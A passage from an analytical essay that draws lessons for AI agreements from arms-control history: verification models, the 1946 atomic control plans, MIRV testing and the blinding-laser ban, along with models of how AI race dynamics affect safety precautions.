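Still, very few states have used biological weapons since then. One explanation that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention is that such weapons are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. Racing alone may therefore be worth less to most states than the 4 in the table, in which case a ban can survive with little checking. States are unlikely to see advanced AI that way while they expect it to bring them wealth and military power.

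Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the late 1990s negotiating a system of visits and declarations to check compliance. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

### What inspectors learn

The American objection adds another loss to the calculation. Let *c* be the value of the secrets a state loses through inspection, and assume that a cheating state avoids this loss by keeping inspectors away from its real work. Restraint is now worth 4 − *c* and cheating is still worth 5 − 3*d*, so restraint is at least as good as cheating only if *c* is no greater than 3*d* − 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheating in time, that limit is 0.5. If they catch all of it, the limit is 2, which is everything the state gains from joint restraint over a joint race.

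The loss from exposed secrets, *c*, usually rises with the detection rate, *d*, because inspectors who see more violations also see more of everything else. Suppose perfect detection would mean a loss of 1, and weaker inspection a proportionately smaller loss. Then any scheme that catches at least half of all cheating works. If perfect detection would mean a loss of 2.5, no scheme works, because light inspection doesn't deter cheating and heavier inspection exposes secrets worth more to the honest state than the deal.

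Inspection strong enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the *transparency-security trade-off* and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, what inspectors learn can help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race, and that state can't credibly promise not to use it. The model also implies that if inspection gave away no useful secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up until cheating was almost certain to be seen.

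They test the theory on three sets of negotiations, including those over Iraq's weapons. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

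Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspectors because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily find one under construction. They reached no similar deal on aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so only close inspection would have been enough to verify a limit. Britain resisted such inspection partly because it would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down.

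The United States and the Soviet Union also failed for years to agree on inspections for intermediate-range missiles. American officials proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept them on their own territory. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987, after the Americans had devised narrower inspections and Soviet leaders had concluded that their military was exaggerating the danger.

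Coe and Vaynman note that these arms races make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, though this does not mean that the trade-off caused all of that arming. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal mainly because any inspection strict enough to satisfy them would reveal too much. This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from ordinary hostility to the other side.

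Compliance with an AI agreement looks difficult to verify without exposing secrets. Verification requires more intrusion when the forbidden thing is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products, as trained models are. Inspections also risk exposing more when other secrets are kept in the same place, and a data centre may hold a company's research and a government's classified work. The very large data centres used to train frontier models are easier to find, so a limit on training may need less intrusion than a limit on use. Rivals could avoid much of the trade-off between verification and secrecy if they agreed on an inspector that both trusted to report only whether a state was complying.

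### Catching a cheat in time

Even good inspections are of little use if nobody acts on the findings. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If inspectors catch 60 percent of cheating in time but the government responds to only half of those cases, *d* falls to 0.3, just below the one-third needed for restraint.

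The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink as a pause continues. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later can advance faster. At the start of the pause, a follower racing in secret would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. After two years, it would need less than six. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

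In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the first day. Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of the United States and China. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out lost secrets. Including them would probably make the limit come sooner. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A pause that stops the training of stronger models but lets the stock of chips grow becomes easier to break every month. Limits on new compute would slow this down but would require more from both countries.

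### When safety costs speed

A state that can't get an agreement may be tempted to move faster by taking fewer precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an arms race. Two formal models of how careful rivals would be give different results on whether it helps if each knows how far the other has got. This matters because sharing information is usually what states can most easily agree on.

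*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

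For two teams with the greatest enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

When two teams race, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak. The winner is weak only if both teams are weak, and both fall in the bottom quarter of the capability range in 1 race out of 16. Teams that know both capabilities cut corners when they are closely matched. They are within a quarter of the range of each other in 7 races out of 16, so dangerous races are more common when teams have this information. Armstrong and colleagues found that dangerous races can instead be more common when each team knows only its own capability, if the teams are less hostile and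 safety precautions slow them down a great deal.

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this trade-off but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a state with score *k*₁ beats a state with score *k*₂ with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 2 and more than 99 percent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the earlier model.

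Whether openness makes the race more dangerous depends on how much luck matters. When a tiny lead settles the race, two states that know they are level will give up a lot of safety to get ahead. As luck matters more, that lead is worth less, and they quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability adjusts more slowly, because it takes risks out of fear that it is weak. Openness also lets a state see when it is too far behind for gambling on safety to make much sense. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with strong enmity, openness makes the race more dangerous when *m* (which rises as luck matters less) is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

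Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one in predictable ways, which describes much recent AI development. But the AI race may not have a finish line, since rivals have often matched a new model within months. Their historical examples illustrate the theory but don't settle the question. The Americans learned from the launch of the first Soviet satellite in 1957 that they were close behind, and this set off a race, whereas the missile race began because they mistakenly believed they were far behind.

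Another result relevant to AI is that both states take less care if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This is closer to the situation in July, when testing caused the damage and no one had won the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the degree of hostility also matters, since a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

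None of these calculations includes a treaty, and openness could have quite different effects under an enforced limit. But they suggest that governments should be careful about what they share, and that telling a rival how to prevent an accident is probably safer than telling it exactly how close it is to taking the lead.

### Playing out the race

The models assume that governments calculate their interests correctly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) examines how people make such decisions under pressure, drawing on 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024.

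Players form four teams, two governments and two technology companies, typically from the United States and China. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator works out the results, partly by judgement and partly by rolling dice. The technology advances towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

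Teams agreed to slow down or jointly develop advanced AI in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources chose to cheat. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it finishing, much as the commitment problem would predict. No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and then agreed to treaties with strict verification.

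That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the facilitators made cheating harder when players had put more effort into verification. They therefore assumed that verification works, so the game can't test whether it does. Asking players in secret whether they want to cheat may also suggest the idea to them, and a team near the end of a game has little reason to fear later retaliation.

The evidence has other limits. The three facilitators had helped design the game and also wrote the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, so the Chinese government's behaviour in the game largely reflects Western guesses. The exercise is useful for finding ways an agreement could break down, but it can't show how often real governments would break one.

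## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

Governments tried to prevent an arms race of this kind in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders had declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly on the bomb, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. The United States published a plan in March and presented a tougher version in June. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal five days later, and by the end of the year the talks had largely stalled.

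### Why inspection was not enough

Five consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote the first version. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The consultants started with the obvious approach, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it.

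The consultants' main difficulty was that the routes to a power station and a bomb are largely the same. A uranium mine looks identical whichever purpose it serves, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would question staff of every rank, keep track of scientists and see industrial secrets. They would also need to understand the technology as well as the operators did to recognise a new kind of factory. Barnard and colleagues doubted that anyone with that expertise would want a job that consisted of policing and auditing.

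Rivalry between states made this worse. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme too, so a ban that relied only on inspection could encourage the violations it was meant to stop.

### An authority that owns the mines

Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself, while governments and companies could operate safer facilities under licence. Because only the authority could mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever the uranium was for. Inspectors would no longer have to prove a motive. An illegal mine would also give early warning, because a state would still need many more steps to build a bomb.

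The authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff stayed ahead of anyone trying to cheat. Because it could not defend a plant against the country where the plant stood, it would spread plants and stockpiles across several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, other governments could seize the ones on their own and would not fall behind.

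The plan depended on uranium being indispensable for nuclear weapons, and the consultants were right that it was, though they misjudged some of the physics. They thought nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in 1952, but such a bomb needs a fission explosion to ignite it, so a state without uranium or plutonium still could not build one. The consultants made a more dangerous mistake in expecting the authority to distribute "denatured" fuel that would be very hard to turn into a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that this was not technically possible.

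### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and revised their plan. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the speech in which he presented it on 14 June, kept the international authority but emphasised punishment. States would agree penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months. He also left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the consultants had proposed.

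Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought it pointless because, once a state had broken the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever happened in the Security Council. Wallace was probably right, but Baruch had made the clause so prominent that it was hard to drop.

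Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that would ban the use, production and possession of atomic weapons and require states to destroy all their stocks within three months. That evening, the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that Gromyko also wanted two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and the other on preventing harmful uses, including methods of control and sanctions. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

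In February 1947, Gromyko told the Security Council that a ban should not wait for a full control system, which would inevitably take time to work out (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He argued that states had already outlawed poison gas in war, so they could do the same for atomic bombs. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the 1925 agreement on gas prohibited its use but let states keep their stocks.

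### Controls first or disarmament first

Both sides said they wanted a world without atomic weapons. The table shows what each risked on the way there.

| Step | Risk to the United States | Risk to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **American order** | | |
| 1. The authority surveys uranium and thorium and takes control of them | Early disclosures help a rival build a bomb sooner | It reveals its mines and possible bombing targets while the Americans keep making bombs |
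| 2. The authority takes over dangerous plants and builds others abroad | Its lead in plants and know-how shrinks, and another state could seize a plant | It gives up its own route to a bomb while the American arsenal remains |
| 3. The United States stops making bombs and disposes of them | It loses its counterweight to the larger Soviet army | The Americans may delay this step or hide some bombs |
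| **Soviet order** | | |
| 1. States ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months | It gives up its bombs with no means of checking for a secret Soviet programme | Little, because it has no bombs to destroy, though the Americans might hide some |
| 2. States negotiate inspection | The Soviet Union can stall, having already got what it wanted | It comes under pressure to admit foreigners |
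| 3. Inspection begins | A Soviet veto can block punishment | Inspectors learn military and industrial secrets |

Barnard and colleagues had arranged the steps of the American plan so that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point. They left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a five-year foreign bomb programme by as much as a year, which was a modest concession. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

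This was an unusually clear case of the commitment problem, since each side would have to make its largest concession before it could be sure of the other's. Smaller steps might have reduced the risk, but they could not have changed the fact that one side had bombs and the other did not.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, apparently by mistake.) Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the report was not binding, and it went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

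The disagreement had narrowed since June. Kihss reported that Gromyko had agreed to let inspectors make everyday decisions by majority vote. In 1948, according to an openly partisan Soviet account on the Marxists Internet Archive, Moscow offered to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time, and the United States refused. The offer would have resolved the dispute over whether the ban or the controls came first, but not how far inspectors could go or who could punish a violation.

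The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, two years and eight months after the vote. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### Why the plan failed

Stalin's bomb programme is the hardest obstacle to discount. He ordered a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Gromyko was speaking from memory, but his account fits what the Soviet government did at the time.

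Soviet secrecy is a more complicated explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. Soviet fears had some basis. Several American generals and commentators at the time favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and inspections would have revealed targets for such an attack.

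In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes telegrams from November 1946 in which Stalin approved adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet position. A Soviet physicist had warned the month before that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Holloway does not conclude that Stalin wanted an agreement. The new bodies would have come under the Security Council, so Stalin may have accepted inspection mainly because he expected he could limit it.

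The American lead in atomic weapons helps explain why the United States offered so little early on. Many officials expected it to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use what it had. The army was also shrinking, and planners wanted the bomb to defend Europe.

Doubts about American sincerity were reasonable too. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was at work. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of that year the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. They say much the same of the Soviets, who also hoped to learn about the American programme. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan.

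Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better diplomacy would have helped, and think agreement would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. This seems right about 1946, although they had much better sources for American decisions than for Soviet ones. One case also can't show that a state with a monopoly on a technology will never share it.

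### What states achieved later

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 when three countries already had the bomb, was much more modest than the agency proposed in 1946. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert material under its supervision to weapons. States kept their own mines and reactors, an arrangement Barnard and colleagues had considered unworkable.

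The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, expanded the agency's role. States that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise never to acquire one and accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that track nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. If they join, the five states that had exploded a device by then (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not help others get the bomb and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no date for disarmament, and many other members complain that the five have not met their obligations.

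President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread, as did the high cost of a bomb and the protection the superpowers offered their allies. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The main weakness of the inspections became clear in Iraq, where the IAEA had been checking the government's declarations without looking hard for anything missing from them. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at the same site.

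In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. States that accept it report more of their activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They also give inspectors access at short notice and let them take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary but in force in more than 140 states. Barnard and colleagues were right that inspectors could miss a secret programme, but they underestimated what inspection could achieve among states that had mostly agreed to forgo the bomb before they had one.

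### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI resembles atomic energy in the features that caused the most trouble in 1946. The same work serves civilian and military purposes, rivals fear what inspectors would learn, and the leading state is reluctant to give up an advantage before it can check on the others. AI inspectors would also have to keep up with a fast-moving science, and people qualified to do that have better-paid jobs elsewhere.

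In other ways AI is harder to control. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies build AI and that it already matters to the whole economy. In 1946, governments ran the atomic programmes and no power station depended on them. People had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while AI has caused no comparable disaster. A state that can reliably retaliate gains little from more warheads, but nobody knows of a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

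Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI in 2021 as more open than nuclear technology had been. That contrast has weakened, because leading developers now keep some of their strongest models to themselves. The leading AI states are much closer in capability than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, which may make agreement easier because no state would have to give up a monopoly.

The largest difference is in what an agency could control. A nuclear weapon still requires uranium or plutonium, as it did in 1946. For an AI version of the IAEA, the best candidate for an equivalent is the advanced chips used for training. Controlling chips would give an agency less control, because anyone with access to a finished model can copy it, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

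## Multiple-warhead missiles and blinding lasers

When a finished weapon is hard to count, states can sometimes limit an earlier stage of its development that is easier to see. The United States and the Soviet Union could have done this around 1969 with missiles that carry several warheads, but did not. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers just before armies began buying them, although the ban included no way to check compliance.

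### Several warheads on one missile

The first intercontinental missiles carried one nuclear warhead each. Later ones could drop several on a single target. A missile with *multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles*, or MIRVs, can send each warhead to a different target. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) compares the device to a "space bus" that drops off its passengers one after another.

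The Pentagon's main public argument for MIRVs was that they would overwhelm the anti-missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Critics worried that MIRVs would make a surprise attack more effective. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, a side that fires 500 missiles destroys 400 and has 500 left against the other side's 600. If every missile carries three, the same 500 missiles deliver 1,500 warheads, enough to aim two at half the silos and one at the rest. They destroy about 880 missiles, leaving the attacker with 500 against 120. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to fire first.

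The political scientist Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, thought this fear was exaggerated. The calculation leaves out missiles on submarines, which an attacker can't easily find, and the land missiles that survived an attack would also carry several warheads. His argument worked better for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In 1969, submarine missiles made up 29 percent of American long-range missiles and bombers, compared with 14 percent of Soviet ones.

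### Why tests were visible and warheads were not

During a full-range missile test, radar and other sensors outside the country can track the "bus" as it changes course and releases its warheads. Once a missile is in its silo, the nose cone hides what the missile carries. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA science official whom Potter quotes, told the Senate that a state could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the missile's outward shape. An inspector would have to look inside the nose cone or X-ray it at close range, and do so on short notice so that no one could swap the contents first. Scoville doubted that either government would allow this.

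A ban on flight tests could therefore be verified even though a ban on deployment could not. It would also achieve much of what a deployment ban would, because a military is unlikely to rely on a missile it has never flown. But this only works before testing is complete. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs described a "point of no return", when one side has tested the weapon enough to trust it. After that, its rival has to assume that the missiles in the silos carry MIRVs.

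A test ban would have had gaps. Witnesses told the committee that the Soviet Union might fly a MIRV bus with only one warhead aboard, test deep inside its own territory, or hide the warheads from radar in clouds of chaff. *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum (Spiers, 1970), proposed closing most of these gaps by banning tests of every kind of multiple warhead and limiting other missile tests to pre-announced flights on agreed ranges.

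The military was not persuaded. In *Proposal for a Moratorium on Certain Strategic Weapons Systems*, Wheeler (1969), chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the Chiefs' view. He accepted that the United States could detect full-range tests of the usual kind but doubted that it could detect unfamiliar ones. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had abandoned an earlier moratorium on nuclear testing without warning in 1961 and set off 113 explosions within a year.

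### How the chance passed

In the summer of 1968, before the first test, an assistant secretary of defense recommended delaying full flight tests until the end of the year, because a ban after them would require very intrusive inspection. According to the memorandum, the Department of Defense's *MIRV Testing*, the delay would cost the Air Force $5 million to $10 million and the Navy nothing, and the missiles could still enter service on schedule. The Pentagon's research office objected that the United States would negotiate from a stronger position after the tests.

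The first MIRV test took place on 16 August 1968. Days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Johnson's plan for arms talks that autumn collapsed. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes what happened under Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969. Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, wanted to offer Moscow a freeze called "Stop Where We Are", which would have banned both MIRVs and missile defences. Nixon forbade it. By June the United States had flown seven tests of land-based missiles with MIRVs and had scheduled another 21 over the following year. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November, neither side brought up MIRVs.

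In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. It did not bind the president. That month the two governments made these offers:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

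Each offer suited the side that made it. The United States had nearly finished testing, so under its own plan it could have gone on stockpiling MIRVs while the Soviet Union could not have developed any. The Soviet plan would have let Moscow catch up in testing, and nobody could have verified compliance with the plan's ban on production. In a memoir that Krepon quotes in *Why MIRV?*, Smith later called this an "ingenious and disingenuous MIRV mismatch" and remarked that a cynic might suspect the two sides of cooperating.

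The official American explanation, in a *Special SALT Brief* (1972), was that the United States had tried to limit the activities that were easiest to verify and the Soviet Union had refused. This is true but incomplete. Kieninger argues from White House records that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to satisfy Congress and keep the weapon, so they added a demand for on-site inspection that they knew Moscow would reject.

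It is much less certain whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a better offer. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials had said their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though it would have left the Soviet Union behind. This is weak evidence, because the negotiator favoured a ban and was recalling private remarks years later. The negotiator also said that Washington refused the delegation's request to add a production ban to the American offer, so the Americans never found out whether the Soviet Union would have accepted one.

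The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in mid-1970, about two months after the Senate vote. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an agreement that capped the number of missile launchers but not of warheads. A companion treaty restricted each country to two small missile-defence sites, which removed most of the Pentagon's stated reason for MIRVs. In 1974 a senator asked the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, why the United States needed them if the Soviet Union had no missile defences. According to Krepon, Schlesinger replied, "We do not," but deployment continued.

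The United States had 1,710 long-range missiles on land and at sea in 1967 and the same number in 1975. Before MIRVs, they could hit at most 1,710 separate targets. Kissinger's deputy put the American total at about 5,900 warheads in June 1972, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union, and Spiers reported plans for more than 7,000 by 1976. The American lead was clearly vulnerable, because the largest Soviet missile could lift seven times as much as the standard American one and so had room for many more warheads. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973, deployed them a year or two later, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

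Kissinger's view changed quickly. In April 1973 he warned Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. The next month he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had, and Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In 1974 the two sides agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRV launchers each, more than either had.

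The situation later proved partly reversible. Under a treaty signed in 1991, the two countries let each other's inspectors look at missile front ends and count the warheads, but this took more than twenty years and a transformation in their relations. A 1993 treaty that would have removed MIRVs from all land-based missiles never entered into force.

### A laser ban with many exceptions

In 1986, at an international Red Cross conference, Sweden and Switzerland first proposed declaring laser attacks on people illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took part in the negotiations. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts, partly to answer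 the objection that being blinded is better than being killed. Sweden then got lasers onto the agenda of a review conference that other governments had called to deal with landmines.

Blinding laser weapons existed by 1995. Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American programmes. The most advanced, the Laser Countermeasure System, clipped onto an M-16 rifle and could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. The Chinese company Norinco was advertising a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Doswald-Beck thought these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer dismiss the danger as remote.

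The American government was still undecided that summer. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to support a ban. According to Human Rights Watch, the government approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle laser on 31 August. The next day, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser in early October, and on 13 October the conference in Vienna adopted the ban as a protocol to an existing convention on conventional weapons. The protocol entered into force in July 1998, after 20 states had agreed to be bound. The United States ratified it in 2009.

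States banned blinding lasers before armies had bought them in large numbers, though perhaps not before their first use. The ICRC described the ban as the first time since 1868, when states prohibited exploding bullets, that they had outlawed a weapon before its use in battle. But *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that Britain had put dazzling lasers on warships in the early 1980s, and that the ICRC considered an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991 an early victim.

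The protocol forbids the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It allows lasers that dazzle temporarily, measure distances, guide bombs or attack optical equipment, and it does not prohibit blindness that these cause incidentally. States must take feasible precautions against such injuries. The protocol does not stop states from making and stockpiling blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that a ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. An Austrian proposal to require states to consult one another about compliance was also dropped for lack of time.

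Armed forces accepted the ban in large part because of these exceptions. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers using ordinary range-finders could face war-crimes charges, so the negotiators placed the duty to take precautions on states. The Pentagon also hoped to stop a small, portable weapon from spreading to armies that might use it against Americans. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the rifle laser had little value and needed a backpack so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else.

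The ban had some effect on what the United States built. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) found that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but appeared to be modifying others into dazzlers. A laser that dazzles from far away can blind at closer range, so whether the weapon is legal may depend on what its designers say it is for.

### Why one ban succeeded

States adopted the agreement that was harder to verify, although ease of verification would predict the opposite. Other countries could have observed most violations of a MIRV test ban, but states never agreed to one. The blinding laser protocol, which they did adopt, has no inspectors and does not restrict production.

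Ease of definition is not a much better explanation for the different outcomes. It was somewhat unclear whether Soviet tests involved MIRVs or simple clusters, but a ban on all multiple warheads would have made that distinction unnecessary. The laser negotiators argued for days over the word "specifically", and they defined blindness using an eye-chart score that a leading specialist told them was unsuitable for laser injuries. But it helped that they could separate the forbidden weapon from the lasers that armies already relied on.

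Timing seems a more promising explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. The same Vienna conference failed to agree on stricter rules for landmines, which armies had used for decades. But landmines were also more useful to those armies than blinding lasers, and two years later many states banned anti-personnel mines anyway, without the United States, Russia or China. The laser campaign was not especially early either. Governments adopted the protocol six weeks after the American contract for prototypes, while the Senate called for restraint about two months before the first MIRVs entered service.

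Military value best explains both cases. MIRVs multiplied the power of missiles the United States already owned, at an estimated cost of $10 billion to $20 billion, and Nixon expected them to preserve an American lead. By comparison, the Army had spent $23 million on the rifle laser. This explanation should be treated with some caution, because the Pentagon declared the laser nearly worthless only after coming under political pressure, and barely a month after ordering 50 of them. The campaign may have lowered the weapon's value by making it embarrassing to own.

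The cases differ in too many ways to show how much each of these causes mattered. They involved different presidents, and the MIRV talks took place during the Cold War and the Vietnam War. But even one case can disprove a general rule. The laser protocol shows that states can ban a weapon without being able to verify compliance, and the MIRV case shows that an early opportunity and workable monitoring are not enough to secure a ban when a leading state wants the weapon.

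Frontier AI is closer to MIRVs than to blinding lasers in its value to leading states. A limit on training would resemble the flight-test ban, because training is easier to observe than use is. It would also have the same weakness, since a state that had already trained a powerful model would keep it, and its rival would have to agree to stop while behind.

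## Talks on autonomous weapons

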